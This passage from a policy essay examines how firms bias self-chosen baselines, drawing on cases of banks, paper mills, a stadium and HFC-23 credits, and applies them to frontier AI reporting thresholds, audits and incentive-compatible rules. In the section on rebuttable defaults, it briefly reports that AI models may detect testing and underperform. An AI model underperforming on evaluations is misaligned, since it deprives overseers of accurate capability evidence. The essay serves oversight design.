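American data allowed a different test, using loans that several banks make jointly to one company. Each bank estimates the probability that the same borrower will default, so having safer customers can't explain a bank's lower estimate. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than others in the same loan. The pattern remained after they controlled for lasting differences between banks, so it wasn't just that some banks are always optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In an earlier version of the paper,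 they put the difference in estimated default probability at up to one percentage point across a bank's whole portfolio.

The low estimates were also less informative. Plosser and Santos found that estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in loan prices than those from well-capitalised banks, so a supervisor couldn't have corrected them just by adding a constant.

To fix this, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes these agreements, limited how much a bank can gain from its models. In 2017 it adopted an output floor, to be phased in over several years. Under the full floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights) can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

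A bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, but a bank whose models give €90 billion can still gain by lowering them. The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans are as safe as its models suggest. That brings back some of the crudeness of Basel I. Plosser and Santos recall in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that Basel I's simple risk weights had drawn criticism.

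### Paper mills and a baseball stadium

Electricity grid operators pay some customers to use less power when supplies are tight or expensive. They measure each customer's savings against a baseline, which estimates what the customer would otherwise have used. In one program, the grid operator in New England set each new customer's baseline at the customer's average use over the first five business days. It then updated the baseline with each day's meter readings, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. The exclusion makes sense because real savings would otherwise lower a customer's baseline. But it also let a customer whose offer was accepted every day keep its first baseline almost indefinitely.

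FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes how a paper mill in Lincoln, Maine, used this rule. The mill bought about 16 megawatts from the grid and produced the rest of its power itself. During the five baseline days in July 2007, it turned down one of its generators between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. and bought about 19 megawatts instead. This cost it about $10,000. Afterwards it ran the generator as usual, and its normal purchases looked like a saving:

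*baseline − metered use = 19 − 16 = 3 megawatts*

Almost every working day after that, the mill offered to cut back, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. That was below the market price, so the offer was almost sure to be accepted. The operator paid $5,015 for the first day. Over about six months, the mill received $379,016 without changing how it operated, 38 times what the five days had cost it.

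Lincoln didn't dispute that it had turned the generator down. It argued that no rule defined "normal" operations, that the generator was unreliable, and that neither the operator nor the company that had enrolled the mill had objected to its baseline. FERC replied that the rules only required the mill to run as it usually did, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. It imposed a $5 million penalty and ordered the mill to repay the money. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records the settlement that ended the case three years later.

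A larger mill at Rumford, also in Maine, did the same on a consultant's advice. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Rumford, the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts in the baseline week, at a cost of $120,000, and expected to recover the money within a week of joining the program. Senior managers repeatedly asked the consultant's firm whether the plan was legitimate, and the firm assured them it was. Consumers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty without admitting fraud, but because it was bankrupt it paid only $200,000 on top of returning its share of the $3.34 million.

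The investigation into Rumford and other customers began with a referral from the grid operator's market monitors. In February 2008, the operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 within days, so that fewer offers would be accepted and baselines would catch up with actual use. Lincoln never had another offer accepted. Changing the baseline formula would have addressed the cause more directly, but the operator thought that could take from several months to more than a year.

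PJM, which runs a grid in the eastern United States, used several baselines, including one that left the customer much less time to prepare. This "same day" method compared power use during an emergency with use in the surrounding hours. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, a company that managed such customers, concerns the publicly owned stadiums in Baltimore. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. In August 2009, they switched on the lights, air handlers and other equipment, then shut them down fifteen minutes before a test of their ability to cut power use.

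In September 2010, on a day with no home game, witnesses saw the lights at the baseball park go on again just after PJM declared an emergency due to start in two hours. The baseline rule had given the stadium a reason to use more power as a shortage approached. PJM refused to apply the same-day method to that event and two others. Enerwise neither admitted nor denied a violation, but paid a $780,000 penalty and gave up $20,726 in profit from registering a generator it knew to be unreliable. The inflated baseline brought in no extra money in either year.

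PJM later tightened its baseline over a related concern, that companies were using very large reductions by some customers to cover for others that fell short. Under the change in FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filing* (2012), the baseline became the lower of the customer's estimated use without the emergency and its average load during five peak hours of the previous year. If a customer's estimate is 8 megawatts, its peak figure is 6 and it uses 3 during the emergency, PJM credits it with 3 megawatts instead of 5. A customer can't raise last year's figure by switching on the lights shortly beforehand. But companies had already sold reductions up to three years ahead under the old rule, and FERC accepted the new rule only on the condition that PJM provide for those commitments.

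Disputes about such counterfactuals continue. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay $1.1 billion (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion*, 2026). The company had collected about half a billion dollars for energy savings that, according to FERC, it neither owned, controlled nor caused (Mondaq, *What Regulators Can't See*). American Efficient contested the allegations.

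### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate about 11,700 times as much as the same weight of CO2. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying it, and industrialised countries could use the credits towards their emissions targets. The baseline was the amount of HFC-23 a factory would have released without the scheme.

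The factory could influence that amount. Suppose it makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and could keep the by-product down to 1.5%, or 150 tonnes. If it lets the share rise to 3%, it destroys 300 tonnes and earns about 3.5 million credits, each for a tonne of CO2, instead of 1.75 million. Profits from the credits could be five times those from selling the refrigerant, according to *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch.

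The scheme capped how much of a factory's production could earn credits each year, which helped expose the problem. EIA (2010), another campaign group, pointed out that output at several plants matched the cap every year, although it had been lower or more variable before credits were available. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method.

The limits also meant that plants could claim credits in some periods but not in others. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, compared these periods using data from registered projects. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it, and their total refrigerant output seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. In a comment on that study, also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) notes that the scheme already had basic safeguards meant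 to establish a realistic baseline.

The excess is hard to estimate. EIA wrote of tens of millions of "phony" credits, but the method was cautious in other ways and left some real reductions uncredited, which may have offset much of the excess across the scheme. Even if the totals balanced, some plants had an incentive to produce more of a powerful greenhouse gas.

Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that the United Nations panel responsible for the method investigated it and confirmed that it had major loopholes, and that the scheme's board suspended the method in 2010. The board was considering a revised version in May 2011, and the EU later barred these credits from its carbon market. Schneider proposed replacing each plant's own record with an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 emissions, so that a badly run plant would no longer earn more than a well-run one.

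### What carries over to AI

| Case | Figure the firm influenced | Error that paid | How others found the bias | Size | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Declared CO2 emissions | Too high | Comparison with measured emissions | 4.5% on average | Reporting of the gap between declared and measured values, checks on cars in use |
| Banks | Borrowers' probability of default | Too low | Comparison with actual defaults and with other banks' estimates | 0.5 to 1 percentage point in Germany | Floor at 72.5% of the standard method |
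| Electricity (Lincoln mill) | Normal purchases from the grid | Too high | Grid operator's monitoring, then meter records | 3 megawatts on top of 16 | Higher minimum offer |
| Carbon credits | HFC-23 produced | Too high | Comparison of periods with and without credits | Disputed | Suspension and revision of the method |

Somebody found a bias in each of these cases, so they don't show how often firms bias their baselines. Industries in which firms supplied accurate figures attract few investigations, and skilful manipulation may go undetected. To estimate how often this happens, somebody would have to check firms at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

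The cases show what can happen when a firm has private information, a financial stake and a partly counterfactual baseline, as frontier AI developers do. Lincoln's defence would suit an AI company particularly well, because no law defines the pace of AI research without significant help from AI, just as no rule defined "normal" for a paper mill. A developer accused of choosing a convenient figure could say that nobody had told it the right one.

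Accurate records offered little protection. Lincoln's meters worked properly, and the refrigerant plants did produce and destroy the gas they claimed for, but both Lincoln and the plants had changed how they operated while the measurements counted. A developer could similarly bring several releases forward into the period that sets its baseline for normal progress, and every date and score in its report would still be true.

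In each case the evidence came from a comparison that the firm didn't control. Regulators had a measured value to compare with each declared one, economists had several banks' estimates for the same borrower, and researchers could see how plants behaved when credits weren't available. AI has a few comparisons of this kind. For example, METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9, while the company's own estimate was 1.7. Comparing the scores that a developer publishes to advertise a model with those it uses to argue that the same model is below a threshold would also be revealing. If the second set is consistently lower, the developer may have a good technical reason, but the incentive could also explain the difference, since carmakers' figures changed direction when their incentive did.

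### Where the comparison breaks down

The statistical methods that exposed the carmakers and banks need far more data than AI developers produce. Suppose declared values exceed measured ones by 4.5% on average, and individual results typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. With 114 results, the standard error (the typical error in the average) is about 0.9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With six results, one from each of six developers, the standard error is about 4.1 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 4.5%.

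AI regulators also have fewer outcomes to check. A bank that underestimates defaults will find out within a few years. But a developer that underestimates the chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon will probably never find out, because even a chance several times higher would usually produce no attack. The problem is less serious for the other baselines. Regulators can compare a forecast of normal progress with later models, and an expected number of incidents with the number that occur, if the developer looks for them properly.

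The gain from a lenient baseline is also less direct in AI. Lincoln could calculate how much it would earn from each megawatt of false savings, but an AI developer can't easily put a dollar value on avoiding a report. That may weaken the temptation to set a lenient baseline, and it would certainly make a motive harder to prove.

Banks and AI developers also differ in when they gain from bias. A bank saves a little capital on every loan for which it lowers an estimate. An AI developer gains only when a lenient baseline moves a result across a trigger. If eight out of ten models are far from a trigger, their developers have little reason to bias the figures, and an average over all ten could look unbiased even if the figures for the other two were biased.

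## Writing rules that make a lenient baseline costly

The European Commission changed its rules on car emissions before carmakers had reported the figures that would count. New England's grid operator acted only after months of paying for savings that didn't exist. Drafters of AI reporting duties can still act early on most baselines, as the Commission did, because the state laws are new or not yet in force. They can reduce what a developer gains from a lenient baseline in several ways, each suited to a different kind of figure.

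### A figure set by officials

The most direct remedy is for a public body to choose the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and adds that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it already faces. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour.

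Having officials set the figure works best where every developer needs the same one and inside knowledge adds little, as with the year whose tools count as the pre-AI baseline. But officials need the skill to choose the figure and keep it current. Arnold and Bernardo list three common worries about such powers: sudden changes that companies can't plan for, agencies that stretch a law beyond its purpose, and agencies that know too little. They propose that the law specify the data and criteria officials must consider, and give the job to a body with access to experts.

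A public baseline fails when the developer still controls the measurement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds encourage strategic behaviour, as bank regulators found under the Basel rules. It proposes tightening requirements when leading developers' capabilities surge and relaxing them in calmer periods.

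A moving requirement is harder to stay just below. But officials would still have to define a calm period, and if they kept updating that definition, a long acceleration would eventually count as calm. The proposal also relies partly on developers crossing thresholds in dangerous-capability tests, so a developer could delay stricter requirements by testing less thoroughly.

### A base period that has already ended

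If the base period is fixed, a gradual acceleration can't raise the baseline it is measured against. The period should end before anyone announces the rule, so that firms can't change their behaviour to influence the baseline. Carmakers could do this because the law based its starting point on cars they had not yet registered.

People can inflate a baseline that is based on a recent period. California's grid operator, for example, averages a customer's power use over the ten most recent days without a call to cut back, then adjusts the average for the customer's latest use. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* that customers usually hear about a call the day before. They can use more power that day to raise the adjustment and collect a larger payment.

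For AI research, a fixed period requires developers to keep old models and records so that they can recalculate scores when the tests change. A new company has no past record, so officials would have to assign it an industry-wide trend. The rule must also specify which models count. Otherwise, a company could choose among several trends within the same period by including or leaving out its small, cheap models. Anterola and colleagues use only models that beat every earlier one from the same company.

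### A default the developer must rebut

A law can presume that a model has reached a trigger unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer then has a reason to find out what its model can do, because it no longer benefits from not knowing.

Anthropic's trials of help with biological protocols show the difference. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the 2-fold increase that Anthropic had registered beforehand as a signal. The samples were small, and the results had no confidence intervals. A rule that applies only when the measured ratio reaches 2 would cover neither model. Under a rebuttable default, the developer would have to show that the true ratio was below 2, which a small trial with a result of 1.97 can't do.

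The default is most expensive for developers when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose the comparison group averages 25% and individual scores typically vary by 15 percentage points. If the measured ratio is 1.5, a trial with about 25 people in each group is enough to put the whole 95% confidence interval below 2. If the ratio is 1.8, the trial needs more than 160 in each group. Some developers of harmless models would find it cheaper to file the report than to run such a trial, which is acceptable only if a report is not very burdensome.

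Developers could also run several trials and submit the one that suits them best, so they should have to register each trial before it starts. Even then, a low score may not mean low ability. Anterola and colleagues note that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may underperform as a result.

Arnold and Bernardo distinguish exemptions by who decides, what evidence they require, and whether they expire. For a capability trigger, an exemption should cover one model and lapse when the developer substantially changes that model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly, though some imprecision is inevitable. Fast decisions would spare developers of harmless models a long wait, but most state agencies would have to hire experts to make them.

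### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum trigger for every company and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. Their lowest cyber trigger uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model reaches the trigger if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts registered in advance. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

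They chose "more than zero" because companies would find it harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to guard against a single lucky attempt. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so this condition adds no protection.

The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose 10 attempts. Performance in this test also improved by up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million. A common minimum therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

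A common minimum reduces the competitive disadvantage of reporting, because rivals with similar results must report too. It would also fill gaps such as the one in Anthropic's policy, which has had no cyber threshold since February 2026. But a minimum that every company will accept may be very weak, like the proposed trigger of five times the usual pace of AI research. Two of the best-known models had also passed the lowest cyber trigger by April, so Anterola and colleagues think the higher triggers for finding vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended targets are now more relevant.

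Companies use similar wording for their thresholds on helping novices with biological weapons, but a shared minimum would also need a suitable test. No current test meets all three requirements of being difficult enough for current models, independently validated, and broad enough to cover the whole process. Enforcing any shared minimum would also require new legislation, because SB 53 holds each developer only to its own framework.

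### Reporting against two baselines

Reporting misuse risk against both a fixed year and the current market has a further advantage: officials can check developers against each other.

Suppose two developers release models in the same week and measure the same kind of risk. The first says its model adds 8% to the current risk and brings the total to 2.16 times the 2021 level, so the market's risk before the release was 2.16 / 1.08 = 2 times that level. The second says its model adds 10% and brings the total to 1.6 times the 2021 level, which implies that the market's risk was only about 1.45 times that level. Both are describing the same market, so at least one of them is wrong.

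However, dual reporting does not address weak testing. If a developer makes little effort to get its model's best performance, both figures will be too low and may still agree.

### A cheap first report

In the earlier model, a firm picks a baseline of 20 + *C*/5, where *C* is the cost of a report in millions of dollars and 20 is the baseline outsiders would choose. The firm therefore picks 30 when a report costs $50 million, but only 20.2 when a first report costs $1 million and has no further consequences.

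The firm will also consider how officials respond to the report. If they impose $50 million of restrictions after one report in ten, the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = $6 million and the firm picks 21.2. If restrictions follow every report, the firm picks 30.2, slightly worse than before. A cheap first report therefore works only if officials make a separate decision about restrictions, based on more evidence than the report.

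For automated AI research, the first report could consist of records that companies can easily compile, such as staff numbers and the division of compute. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing commercially sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as outside auditors or senior officials. Confidentiality makes reporting easier for the company, but it removes the public criticism that discourages lenient baselines. A sensible compromise would be to publish the baseline and method but keep the sensitive inputs confidential.

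### Changing a baseline

Developers sometimes need to correct a baseline, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any threshold in law must be open to change. The danger is that a developer makes the change after seeing an inconvenient result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on established standards for a sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and analyses the risks. California's SB 53 doesn't require this order, and it lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

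A stricter rule would require the developer to announce the change in advance, give its reasons, and recalculate recent results under the old baseline. In the invented example of Anthropic's three policy versions, models were improving by 18 points a year, which was 2.25 times the baseline in the April wording but only 1.29 times the baseline in the July wording. A report with both ratios would show that the company had fallen below a doubling because it changed the baseline, and that its research had continued at the same pace.

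The notice period has to be long enough that the developer can't predict which reports the new baseline would let it avoid. A company that sees early test results three months before a release could give 30 days' notice knowing exactly which report it would avoid. The new baseline should therefore apply only to models whose testing begins after the notice.

A waiting period for new baselines delays honest corrections as well as convenient ones. The law could let developers tighten a baseline immediately and make them wait only to loosen it, but it isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens the baseline, as Anthropic's April change showed. A practical test is to apply the new baseline to the developer's last five models. If any report that was due under the old baseline would no longer be required, the change should count as a loosening.

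A developer cannot recalculate a baseline without the old data. A rule that requires recalculation must therefore also require developers to keep their test results, and to keep the models themselves if the tests may change.

### Charging for headroom

Economists have also designed payment rules under which a firm does best by stating the figure it really expects. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed one that Soviet planners introduced in 1971. Under ordinary piecework rules, a factory manager wanted the planners to think that the factory could produce little, because they would then set an easy target. The reform let the manager revise the target, but made the bonus depend on it:

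*bonus = fixed amount + β × target + α × (output above target) − γ × (output below target)*

If α is smaller than β and β is smaller than γ, a manager who knows how much the factory can produce does best by setting the target at exactly that amount. With a lower target, the manager loses more bonus than they earn back by exceeding it. With a higher target, the penalty for missing it is larger than the extra bonus.

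Weitzman noted that the same rule could draw out honest cost estimates from government contractors, who usually have a reason to state costs that are too high. An AI baseline has the same structure when a higher figure gives the developer more headroom before it must report. Suppose that a developer pays 2 for each unit of baseline it declares and 3 for each unit by which the actual figure exceeds the declaration, and gets back 1 for each unit it doesn't use. If the actual figure turns out to be 10, the costs are:

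| Declared | Charge for the declaration | Charge for overshoot | Refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

For each unit it declares above the true figure of 10, the developer loses 2 and gets back only 1. For each unit it leaves out below 10, it saves 2 but loses 3. The developer therefore does best by declaring the true figure, even though officials don't know that figure at the time.

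If the developer is uncertain, it should declare a figure for which the chance of staying within it is

*(3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2*

That is its median estimate. A charge of 5 for overshoot would raise the chance to (5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 3/4, so the developer would declare more headroom. A developer that dislikes risk would also declare more than its median.

The charge must outweigh what the firm saves by avoiding reports. In the earlier model, each extra point of baseline saved the firm $1 million in expected reporting costs. A firm that is sure of its true figure pays only one more unit of the charge for each extra point it declares, so it will still exaggerate unless a unit is worth more than $1 million. At $1 million a unit, an honest declaration of 10 costs $20 million. Officials could return most of that money as a flat credit without changing the incentive. A credit of 18 units reduces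 the three totals to 4, 2 and 4, and the honest declaration still costs the least.

The charge also gives the developer a new reason to undercount. If 10 incidents occur and it records only 8, it can declare 8 and pay 16 instead of 20. The rule encourages the developer to forecast honestly how many incidents officials will see, but that forecast is useful only if officials see all the incidents that occur.

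Weitzman acknowledged that the Soviet rule reduced the ratchet effect without removing it. He had little evidence of how the rule worked in practice, beyond scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. The case for a headroom charge therefore rests on theory.

### Testing declared baselines at random

Random selection can also encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which electricity customers declare their own baselines. When power is short, the company running the scheme randomly selects some customers and pays them for using less than they declared. The others pay a penalty if they use less than they declared. Inflating a baseline therefore increases a customer's payment if they are selected but leads to a penalty if they aren't.

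Suppose that electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the reward for saving one is 24 cents, the penalty is at least 12 cents, and the company selects each customer with a probability of one in five. A customer who overstates its baseline by one kilowatt-hour gains 24 cents a fifth of the time, an average of 4.8 cents. The rest of the time it must either pay the penalty or buy a kilowatt-hour it doesn't need, which costs at least 9.6 cents on average. Exaggeration stops being a losing bet only when the chance of selection rises above

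*12 / (24 + 12) = 1/3*

Under these conditions, declaring truthfully is each customer's best strategy whatever the others do, provided the reward is high enough to persuade every customer to cut back. The proof assumes that each customer has a definite maximum use and gains nothing from using more.

The 2019 program allows for customers whose use varies unpredictably and who get some value from extra power. Without a penalty, Muthirayan and colleagues show, such customers would declare very high baselines. With one, the average exaggeration is

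*(d + λ) × p × r / (1 − p)*

where *p* is the chance of selection, *r* the reward, *d* how readily the customer changes its use, and λ is smaller the harsher the penalty. Raising the chance of selection from 10% to 50% makes the exaggeration nine times as large. Selecting fewer customers keeps them more honest, but the company must then recruit more of them to save the same amount of power.

Customers with unpredictable use would sometimes pay penalties even if they were honest, so the program can waive penalties for errors within a set band. The band can increase how much customers exaggerate by up to its width. The European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates involves the same trade-off.

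A developer could state how long a set of its own research tasks takes without AI, and an outsider could then choose at random which of those tasks its staff must do without AI. If its estimates were too high, the results would show it. But this only checks the speed of individual tasks. A company can't turn off AI for half of a research programme and compare the two halves a year later.

### Which baselines officials can check

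Both payment rules work only if someone later observes the outcome. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which treats AI regulation as a problem of designing incentives under statistical uncertainty, also bases its requirements on observable evidence, such as a model's accuracy. AI baselines differ greatly in whether they ever produce such evidence.

| Baseline | Later evidence | Could a charge for error work? |
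|---|---|---|
| Compute for a planned training run | Chip and data-centre records | Yes |
| Incidents expected next quarter | Incidents that occur | Yes, if outsiders can check the count |
| Next model's expected score | Its actual score | Yes, if testers try equally hard each time |
| Scores of people using the tools of 2021 | A repeat trial | Partly, because people have since learned from chatbots |
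| Losses from cybercrime without AI | Records from before modern AI | Partly, because other conditions have changed |
| Chance of a biological attack without AI | Almost none | No |
| Pace of AI research without AI | None | No |

Anterola and colleagues draw the same contrast between cyber and biological risk. Incident records and simulated attacks can show that an estimate of cybercrime risk is wrong, but experts on biological attacks can only make their estimates more careful and state their uncertainty.

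The last row matters most for Anthropic's threshold, which partly depends on how fast research would have gone without significant help from AI. Penalties for error can't keep that estimate accurate, because nobody will ever learn the right answer. A law could instead base the duty to report on a fixed historical pace, which officials can recalculate, and have the company include its estimate of progress without AI in its explanation. The company would then have less reason to skew the estimate, because doing so couldn't prevent a report.

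### When the remedy causes trouble

A public body can choose a bad baseline, and the industry may have influenced the choice. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, so officials may have to rely on the companies' own experts. An official's mistake affects every developer at once.

But a mistake in a shared baseline is easier to correct. If officials set the normal pace of progress at 10 points a year and later decide that it should have been 8, they can multiply every past ratio by 1.25. If each developer had used its own undisclosed baseline, officials would have to reconstruct every calculation. The possibility of capture is a good reason to make officials publish their data and reasons and review the baseline on a fixed schedule. But it does little to justify letting developers choose the baseline, since they have a more direct interest in the result.

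A common minimum could also become the most that any company does. SB 53 makes this more likely by penalizing companies that break their own frameworks. The risk is worth taking when the minimum raises the standards of the weakest companies. The risk is harder to justify for a trigger of five times the usual pace of research, which would raise few standards and could give Anthropic a reason to abandon its stricter factor of 2.

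Cautious defaults and reports that are easy to file will produce more reports, and officials may miss the important ones. The severity of this problem depends on the baseline. If ten large developers each reported their pace of research every quarter, officials would receive forty reports a year, which a small team could read. Incident reports could be far more numerous, since each developer might record dozens a month. Incidents therefore justify a narrow definition and a higher trigger, even if some cases are missed. For the pace of research, officials could ask every large developer for its figures each quarter and require no trigger for the first report.

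## Auditing a baseline the developer set

Officials who collect developers' figures every quarter still need somebody to check those figures, and the value of the check depends on what the auditor looks for. The auditor can examine whether a developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework's baselines and thresholds are defensible (an adequacy audit).

A developer can comply fully with a lenient framework. The invented firm that counted 22 incidents in March, for example, had set its baseline at 14 and committed to reporting any count above twice that, or 28. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the firm counted correctly, compared the count with the threshold, and was right not to file a report. An auditor checking whether the framework is adequate would ask why the baseline is 14 when the previous year's average was 10. A baseline of 10 would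 have set the threshold at 20 and made March reportable.

A lenient baseline makes a compliance audit easier to pass, because a developer that seldom has to act has few chances to fail. Vague wording has a similar effect, because an auditor can't confirm or refute a claim that progress is "substantially" faster than "historical rates". According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders have mostly measured models and seldom verified companies' claims, partly because few of those claims are specific enough to verify.

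### What the existing schemes check

| Scheme | Does it check compliance? | Does it check adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois' annual audit, from 2028 | Yes | Only indirectly, through internal controls |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's external review of risk reports | In part | Yes, but it is mandatory only in some cases |
| External evaluators under the EU Code | No, they mainly test the model | In part, because they form their own view of the risk |
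| Embedded evaluators promised in September 2026 | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |
| White House accord | Yes | Nobody has the job of deciding |

Illinois requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California's and New York's laws do not. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and must evaluate both "substantial compliance with the Act" and the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The act also sets rules for access and record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

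Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' own documents. The auditor now does the checking, but the developer still writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. The part about internal controls helps a little, because an auditor could report that the team whose model is under test can also change the baseline without anyone else's approval. That would be a finding about controls, so the auditor wouldn't have to decide what the right baseline is.

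Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of audit. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers may also receive a nearly unredacted version of a risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, including any disagreement with its key claims. Anthropic must arrange this second review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

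The first condition is circular. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which depends on the company's own baseline for the pace of progress. A lenient baseline would therefore postpone the mandatory review of that baseline. Because the company based its November announcement on future models, it could argue either way about whether a review is now mandatory. The problem is less severe because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, and the company says it is working towards making reviews regular.

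The review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before the board and the Trust receive it. The reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it may later require the review to come first.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models and help monitor them after release, with exceptions for "similarly safe" models and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. In the formula *N > k × B*, these evaluators check *N*, the value being compared with the baseline, more than they check *B*, the baseline itself.

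Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Such a body could apply its own standard, and so could check whether a developer's baseline is adequate. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

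In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could see a company choose its baseline, while an annual auditor can only reconstruct the choice afterwards. But this helps the public only if the company lets the evaluators criticise the choice openly.

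Later that month, the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary accord. Each developer promised "robust internal controls", an internal team to run them, an outside auditor to evaluate both, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The Cato Institute, which broadly welcomes the accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether the controls are "robust". If none does, the auditor can confirm that a control exists but has no standard for judging whether it is robust.

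### An audit in eight steps

Anterola and colleagues complain that companies' thresholds are often "incomparable or unauditable", and that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. An adequacy audit of a baseline is still possible if the auditor has the right access:

| Step | What the auditor needs | What should count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the dated baseline and the reasons for it | The framework, internal memos and calculations | There is no written baseline, or no reason for it |
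| 2. Confirm that it came before the results | Version histories and dated test logs | The developer chose it after seeing the results and didn't say so |
| 3. Recompute the result under other defensible baselines | The scores, dates or counts behind the result | Most alternatives reverse the result, and the developer reported only its own |
| 4. Rerun a sample of the tests | The models, including old ones and versions without safeguards, and enough computing power | The auditor gets a materially different score |
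| 5. Compare with outside data, such as the ECI | Public data and the developer's equivalent scores | The gap is larger than the likely error, and the developer can't explain it |
| 6. Inspect compute and release records | Compute accounts and internal release dates | A relevant model or training run is missing |
| 7. Read the change log against the texts | Every version, with drafts | The log omits a loosening or calls it a clarification |
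| 8. Interview staff | Private interviews with people the auditor chooses | Several accounts contradict the written reasons |

The first step is to check whether the developer has specified a baseline, and the audit may end there if it hasn't. Of the four cyber threshold entries that Anterola and colleagues classify, only Google DeepMind's specifies the world it compares the model with. An auditor can check whether a baseline exists in practice by giving two teams at the company the same invented test result and asking each separately whether it crosses the threshold. If they disagree, the wording leaves the decision to whoever applies it.

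For the second step, the best evidence is a record the developer made before it had anything to gain. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors register their own test protocols in advance, stating the questions, measures and success criteria. A developer could register a baseline in advance too, leaving a sealed copy with the auditor if the figure is confidential.

### Recomputing the result

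The third step needs care, because an auditor who tries enough baselines will nearly always find one that reverses the result. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, ran from well below a doubling to well above it. The auditor should therefore list the defensible alternative baselines before calculating anything, and report the result under each of them.

Suppose there are six defensible baselines, and a report is due under five of them. A developer that uses the sixth may have good reasons. If its choice had nothing to do with the outcome, it would still land on that one a sixth of the time. A pattern is more telling. If a developer makes four separate choices, each among three defensible options, and picks the most lenient every time, the chance of that happening by accident is

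*(1/3)⁴ = 1/81*

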